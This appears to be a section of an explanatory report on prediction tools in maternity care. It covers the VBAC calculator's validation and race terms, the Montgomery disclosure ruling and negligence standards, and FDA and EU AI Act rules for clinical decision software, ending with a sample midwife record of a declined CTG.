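Counting women scheduled for a caesarean as women who did not give birth vaginally can make a validation study misleading. Fonseca, Rodriguez and Maya Salazar (2019), in *Validation of a predictive model for successful vaginal birth after cesarean section*, did this when they tested the 2009 version on 483 women at a Colombian hospital, 280 of whom had been scheduled for a caesarean on admission. The AUC was 0.95, far higher than the 0.77 at the hospitals where the developers had fitted the model. Yet none of the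 26 women with a predicted chance of 71 to 80% gave birth vaginally.

Staff in Colombia were not using the calculator. They chose between labour and a caesarean mainly by examining the pelvis and cervix, and the 2009 version of the calculator also includes the state of the cervix. Much of the high AUC therefore reflects how well the model predicted the doctors' choices. Among the 203 women who tried labour, 86% gave birth vaginally. If the doctors had been using the calculator, the same way of counting would have made it look more accurate the more closely they followed it.

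The calculator predicts what will happen *if* a woman tries labour, so a planned caesarean leaves the prediction untested. The prediction would be fully self-fulfilling if it changed the course of the labour. For example, an obstetrician who has read "25%" in the notes might call a slow labour stalled sooner than she would have with a score of 75%. This is plausible, but Rubashkin and colleagues followed conversations in pregnancy, not labours, so they could not check it.

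The current version of the VBAC calculator still relies on data from births between 1999 and 2002, before the calculator existed. This avoids the problem of retraining a model on outcomes that it has influenced, but it also means that the calculator reflects obstetric practice from a quarter of a century ago.

### Public weights, private scores

Secrecy and complexity, two of Burrell's three sources of opacity, did not apply to the calculator. Its weights were published in a journal, and a clinician could work out a score by hand. Many women still didn't know where their scores had come from, because their clinician did not tell them.

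Chloe, a Black woman in the study by Rubashkin and colleagues, asked at her first appointment whether she could have a VBAC. Her obstetrician answered, "Oh no. We'll schedule your C-section." Chloe had to press for the reasons before she learned that they were her weight, her age and being African-American. Justine, a white woman with a score of 77%, heard that her factors were in her favour, but nobody mentioned that being white was one of them. She had no reason to ask, because she was free to choose either kind of birth, and she chose a caesarean.

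Some clinicians knew the formula no better than their patients did. One specialist described the calculator as a script that people passed on in training without discussing why each step mattered. *Reexamining the use of race in medical algorithms* (2024) notes that the American obstetricians' college had endorsed the calculator, and trainees at some hospitals had to calculate a score for every eligible patient. They could easily have looked at the weights, but had little encouragement to question them.

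Clinicians can also keep women uninformed without any calculator. In the Netherlands, where VBAC is common, Vankan, Schoorel and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of the use of a decision aid*, say that carers inform many women poorly for fear that caesareans would become more frequent. In this case, withholding information favours labour over caesarean. The law partly determines what clinicians have to disclose, but in both countries they could have given women a better explanation without changing the mathematics.

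The public formula did make the calculator easier to correct. Critics could point to the race terms and calculate how much they lowered a particular woman's score, and some clinicians avoided the terms by entering every woman as white. If a deep network had learned the same association from postcodes and types of insurance, it might have lowered Black women's scores by just as much, and critics would have had no single weight to object to. But a midwife still could not learn from the formula's weights why Black women in the data had fewer vaginal births, or whether a 60% chance was high enough for the woman she was advising.

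### Tools that add care or accompany an induction

The harm a wrong score does depends on what staff may do with it. Staff who use Tommy's tool may add to the care it recommends but never reduce it, so a woman whose risk score is too high gets scans she didn't need. With the VBAC calculator, a woman whose score is too low may lose an option she wanted. The surveys described earlier recorded how staff and women experienced Tommy's tool. Researchers would have to compare outcomes with those of similar services that lack the tool to learn whether it prevents early births or stillbirths.

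Another American calculator estimates a woman's chance of a caesarean when she comes into hospital to be induced. It predicts the same outcome as the Australian model of Hu and colleagues, but clinicians have used this one in care. In *Maternal Morbidity and Birth Satisfaction After Implementation of a Validated Calculator*, Hamm, McCoy and colleagues (2020) studied outcomes among 1,610 women at the University of Pennsylvania. With the calculator in use, the caesarean rate was 8 percentage points lower, the maternal complication rate was 6 points lower, and women rated the quality of their care more highly.

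Hamm and colleagues report an association between the calculator's use and these improvements, but they did not randomise which women's carers saw a score. A hospital that introduces a calculator may also be changing its guidelines, training its staff or reviewing its caesareans more closely. If the rate would have fallen by 5 points anyway, the calculator would account for only 3 points of the 8-point fall. Statistical adjustment can allow for recorded differences between the women, such as age or BMI, but not for a new consultant who is more patient with slow labours. If the calculator did cause the improvements, the fear that a high predicted risk makes staff operate sooner was unfounded where it was used.

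The QUiPP trial shows how large such an error could be. The rate of unnecessary admissions was well below the 25% that its researchers had assumed for usual care, but this was just as true in the units without the app. If they had studied only the units with the app and compared them with that 25%, they would have credited the app with preventing more than half of unnecessary admissions.

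## Law and professional rules: what a clinician must be able to explain

A midwife or obstetrician may have to justify a decision about a woman's care to a court, an employer or a professional regulator. UK courts apply one standard to the clinician's choice of treatment and another to what the clinician told the woman about it, and a computed risk can be relevant under both.

### The Montgomery case

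The leading UK case on telling patients about risk comes from maternity care. Nadine Montgomery had her first baby in Lanarkshire, Scotland, in 1999. She was just over five feet tall and had insulin-dependent diabetes, which tends to make babies large, particularly around the shoulders. Diabetic mothers had a 9 to 10% risk of shoulder dystocia. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not mention this risk, although Mrs Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. Dr McLellan thought a serious injury very unlikely. She also believed that any diabetic woman told about dystocia would ask for a caesarean, and that having one was not in women's interests.

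The baby's shoulders got stuck, and staff took 12 minutes to free him. Lack of oxygen left him with cerebral palsy, and the delivery damaged nerves in one arm. A planned caesarean would have prevented both injuries.

Dr McLellan used an estimate with a cut-off, much as a clinician might use a computed risk. She would have offered a caesarean if she expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kilograms at birth. From a scan at 36 weeks she estimated 3.9 kilograms, but the baby weighed 4.25. Such estimates can be out by 10% either way, so the true weight could have been between about 3.5 and 4.3 kilograms. She ignored this margin because otherwise "you would be sectioning virtually all diabetics". She had also calculated the weight for 38 weeks, five days before the planned induction, and accepted in court that the right date would have put the estimate above her cut-off.

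The Scottish courts found for the hospital. They asked whether a responsible body of doctors would also have kept silent, and they looked mainly at the risk of grave injury, which was tiny. The seven Supreme Court judges disagreed on both points and found unanimously for Mrs Montgomery, as the Law Gazette reports. Shoulder dystocia is itself a frightening emergency that can injure the mother, so she should have heard about the 9 to 10% risk of it.

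The judges held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make sure a patient knows of any material risk in the recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The judges were mainly concerned with doctors but said the ruling is also relevant to other healthcare providers, which would include midwives.

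A clinician may withhold information about a material risk if the patient doesn't want to know, if telling her would seriously damage her health, or if she cannot decide in an emergency. The clinicians who expected Fit4Labour to lead to more requests for caesareans could not lawfully withhold such information for that reason.

### Telling a woman her computed risk

Montgomery did not involve software, and both sides accepted the risk figure of 9 to 10%, so applying the ruling to a computed risk requires some inference. The duty to disclose a risk does not depend on how the risk was estimated. If a well-validated model estimates a woman's risk of dystocia at 15% and her midwife would otherwise have quoted 3%, withholding the higher figure would be hard to defend.

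What the midwife must say is less clear when the figure comes from a model that nobody has tested on similar women. Repeating the figure could mislead the woman, but withholding it could look like concealment if the baby is injured. The safest course is probably for the midwife to disclose the high result and explain why she gives it little weight.

A hospital could not meet the duty by setting its software to show only risks above, say, 5%. The judges said that materiality "cannot be reduced to percentages", because it also depends on what the risk would mean for the woman's life and on her alternatives. The choice of outcome also matters, because a model trained only on lasting injuries to the baby would have shown Mrs Montgomery a risk well below 1%, and she would still not have known about the emergency she had a one in ten chance of facing.

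Under the test, the woman needs to understand how serious her situation is and what each option offers and risks. The clinician doesn't have to explain how a model reached its estimate. The judges warned against "bombarding the patient with technical information", and a chart of SHAP values could easily do that. Opacity alone therefore doesn't prevent a midwife from meeting the duty, though it may hinder the fuller kind of shared decision that Bjerring and Busch want. If the woman asks why her risk is high and nobody can tell, the midwife should say so.

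Uncertainty is different because it can change what a woman chooses. In the invented dystocia model described earlier, a woman 155 centimetres tall whose baby weighs 4,200 grams has a risk of 15%. But before the birth, the weight is estimated from a scan, with a margin of error of 10% either way. Suppose the curve for weight adds 0.5 to the log-odds at 3,780 grams and 1.9 at 4,620 grams, the two ends of that margin. Her risk could then be as low as 8% or as high as 26%. A woman who would want a caesarean above 20% should be told this range, because the screen shows only the 15%, even though the model is fully interpretable.

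The Supreme Court later limited the duty to discuss alternatives. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a case about a man who died of a heart condition, it held that professional standards determine which alternative treatments are reasonable. A midwife or obstetrician therefore does not have to discuss every option that a program can rank.

### Negligence when a clinician follows or overrides a tool

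For the treatment itself, courts use the Bolam test, from a 1957 case. A clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of opinion in her profession would accept what she did as proper. Since the Bolitho case, that opinion must also stand up to rational analysis. Mrs Montgomery's lawyers had argued that Dr McLellan was negligent under this test too, because she did not operate in response to an abnormal CTG. The trial judge rejected that claim, and the appeal concentrated on the advice.

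The questions below are inferences from the general test, not rulings on software.

| What the clinician did | What a court would probably ask |
|---|---|
| Operated because of a high-risk alert, and the baby was well | Did she check the trace and the woman first? Would responsible obstetricians operate on such a result? |
| Accepted a reassuring result, and the baby was injured | Had anyone tested the tool on women like this one? Which signs at the bedside contradicted it? |
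| Overrode a high-risk alert, and the baby was injured | What did she know that the program did not? Would responsible midwives have called an obstetrician anyway? |

Evidence that a tool had been validated would help a clinician who had followed it, but would not be a complete defence. Fit4Labour misses most of the babies who come to severe harm, so a midwife who saw thick meconium could not defend doing nothing by citing a green result. Following common practice is not a complete defence either. An English court could ask whether using a single VBAC cut-off for women with very different priorities can be logically justified.

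The Bolam test also ties the standard of care to what clinicians currently do. While few wards use a tool, a midwife can easily defend working without it. If most midwives used it, one who ignored it without a reason would be in a weaker position, even if no trial had shown that it helped babies. It became hard to practise without CTG in a similar way.

Parents who sue must also show that different care would probably have prevented the injury, and a predicted risk doesn't show this. The earlier caesarean example assumed that an emergency operation prevents lasting injury in 2% of babies with acidaemia. If injuries fall from 3% to 1%, two-thirds of the babies injured without an operation would have escaped injury, which is more than half and so enough for "probably". If injuries fall from 5% to 3%, only 40% would have escaped, and the parents would need further evidence about their own child.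 The threshold for operating is the same in both cases, because it depends only on the difference of two percentage points.

In the NHS, the hospital trust normally pays for its employees' negligence, and parents might also sue the manufacturer over a defect in the software. It is unclear how a court would divide the blame between a midwife who believed a wrong result, the trust that bought the software and the manufacturer.

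### American rules: can the clinician check the basis?

Clinicians can pass on only what they have learned about a tool, and much of that has to come from the manufacturer. In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a program as a medical device can depend on how well its recommendations are explained. Since 2016 the law has exempted decision-support software that meets four criteria. The fourth is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. The FDA's current interpretation of the criteria is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the consultancy Innolitics has transcribed in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

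The table applies the criteria to two of the tools discussed earlier.

| To be exempt, the software must | Program that reads the CTG | VBAC calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Not analyse a medical image or signal | Fails | Passes |
| Work with medical information, such as history and test results | Fails | Passes |
| Support a professional's judgement without directing it | Fails if it tells staff when to operate | Unclear |
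| Let the professional review the basis for the recommendation | Fails, because the decision is urgent | Probably passes, if it shows its inputs and the studies behind it |

The third answer for the calculator is unclear because the FDA's position has shifted. The FDA's *Step 6* web page, which is apparently older, lists any risk score for a specific condition as failing that criterion. Under its January 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against some software that gives a single output, such as a score for future heart disease based on ordinary clinical details. It would still regulate a score that predicted a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours. This policy covers only software for professionals, so a VBAC calculator on a public website for women would not qualify.

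To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends giving users the software's purpose, its inputs, a plain description of the method, the data behind it, the validation results, and a warning about any missing or unexpected data for the patient. The English clinicians interviewed about OxSys asked for many of the same things. But the FDA also wants users to have information about the individual recommendation. In one of its examples, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the criterion partly because clinicians cannot see which key variables influenced its suggestions. A SHAP chart would name such variables, but it is debatable whether that alone would let a clinician review the basis for a recommendation.

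No explanation could exempt the CTG program, because it analyses a signal. The FDA gives the example of software that uses a fetal heart monitor and other sensors to time a caesarean. It also holds that urgent decisions rule out independent review, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for it and automation bias increases under pressure. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA has not made clear which decisions count as time-critical. A woman discussing VBAC at her first appointment has months to decide, but it is less clear whether a calculator used on admission for induction informs a time-critical decision.

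A program that fails a criterion can still be legal, but it is subject to FDA oversight, which can include review before sale. In effect, American law lets a clinician's ability to check a recommendation replace some of the regulator's checking, except when the program analyzes signals or is used in emergencies.

### European and British rules

The European Union's AI Act places duties on makers and users of "high-risk" systems. A program that interprets CTGs would normally count as one, because it is a medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. Article 13 of the Act as adopted in 2024 requires the maker to design the system so that users can interpret its output, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, including by recognising automation bias and by disregarding or overriding an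 output. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign this oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Makers and hospitals can meet these duties with an opaque model if staff know what its output means and when not to rely on it.

The duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Regulators will therefore have to decide whether retraining a model on new births is a significant change.

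Hospitals already have a duty to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Act originally required them to ensure a sufficient level of understanding, but the July regulation weakened that requirement.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation only for certain decisions based on Annex III systems, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*. A woman whose carers used a CTG program that is high-risk only as a medical device therefore appears to have no such right. Annex III does include emergency patient triage, so a model for ambulance crews like the Polish one might be covered. The patient would then be entitled only to an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision, according to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. A midwife could explain both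 without knowing how the model works.

The rules for AI medical devices may soon change again. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making the device regulations the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). The proposal would remove the AI Act's high-risk requirements for these devices, although the Commission could later reinstate some of them (Petrie-Flom Center, *AI in Medicine*). The European Parliament is due to vote on the revision of the device rules in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026).

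The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces Great Britain's own device rules. In 2024 the agency, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published transparency principles for machine-learning devices. The principles, which are not binding, call for clear information about a device's intended use, development and performance. They call for information about its logic only where that is available, which leaves room for opaque models.

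### An override at the woman's wish

Professional rules add duties that apply whether or not a computer estimated the risk. The General Medical Council, which registers British doctors and took part in the Montgomery case, told doctors in its guidance at the time to mention a serious adverse outcome even if it was very unlikely, and less serious complications if they were frequent. The Nursing and Midwifery Council's Code requires midwives to respect a person's right to refuse treatment. They must also record, at the time or soon afterwards, the risks that arose and the steps taken to deal with them.

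Suppose a woman with no known risk factors is in labour with her second baby at 39 weeks. She wants to use the birthing pool while her midwife listens to the baby's heartbeat at intervals. A program that combines a short admission CTG with her history shows "high risk: 6%" for acidaemia, twice the ward's average of 3%, and recommends continuous CTG, which she declines.

The woman is entitled to refuse the monitor. An adult with capacity decides which treatment to accept, and English courts have held since the 1990s that this includes refusing a caesarean that her baby may need. Because she has refused only the monitor, the midwife still has to check the program's inputs, consult an obstetrician and watch for changes. The midwife also has to make sure that the woman understands the result, because she would be deciding about the wrong risk if she took 6% to be the chance of her baby dying.

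The midwife's record might look like this.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The result | 14:10. Program version 3.2: high risk, 6% for acidaemia. Recommends continuous CTG. |
| Checks on the inputs | History entered correctly. Good signal, and mother's pulse distinct from baby's heart rate. |
| The midwife's own assessment | Baby's heart rate 135, no decelerations heard. Waters clear. Cause of high result unknown. |
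| Her advice | Continuous CTG recommended because of the result. |
| What she told the woman | About 6 in 100 babies with this result have a low cord pH, against 3 in 100 overall, and most of them come to no lasting harm. In trials, continuous CTG halved seizures, which are rare, but led to more caesareans. |
| The woman's decision | Repeated the risk in her own words. Declines CTG because she wants to move freely and use the pool. Accepts listening at intervals. |
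| Who else knew | 14:20. Discussed with the obstetrician on duty, who offered to see her. |
| Next steps | Listen every 15 minutes. Offer CTG again if the heart rate changes, meconium appears or she asks for an epidural. |

A note saying only "CTG declined, aware of risks" would not show what the woman knew. The midwife should also avoid writing "false alarm", because she cannot yet know whether it was one, and should not guess at a reason for the score.

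The version number and the exact percentage are worth recording because they may be needed years later. The Supreme Court decided Mrs Montgomery's case more than fifteen years after the birth, and in that time a manufacturer would probably have replaced the model several times. The AI Act requires hospitals to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, so the midwife's note could be the only surviving evidence of what the screen showed.

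The record should distinguish the midwife's advice from the woman's wish. If the midwife recommended the monitor and the woman refused it, a court would mainly ask whether the woman had the information she needed. If the midwife thought the alert was wrong and advised against the monitor, the court would also ask whether responsible midwives would have given that advice, and the woman's agreement would not settle that question. If meconium appeared an hour later, the 6% figure would be out of date, and the midwife would have to offer the monitor again and record the new answer.
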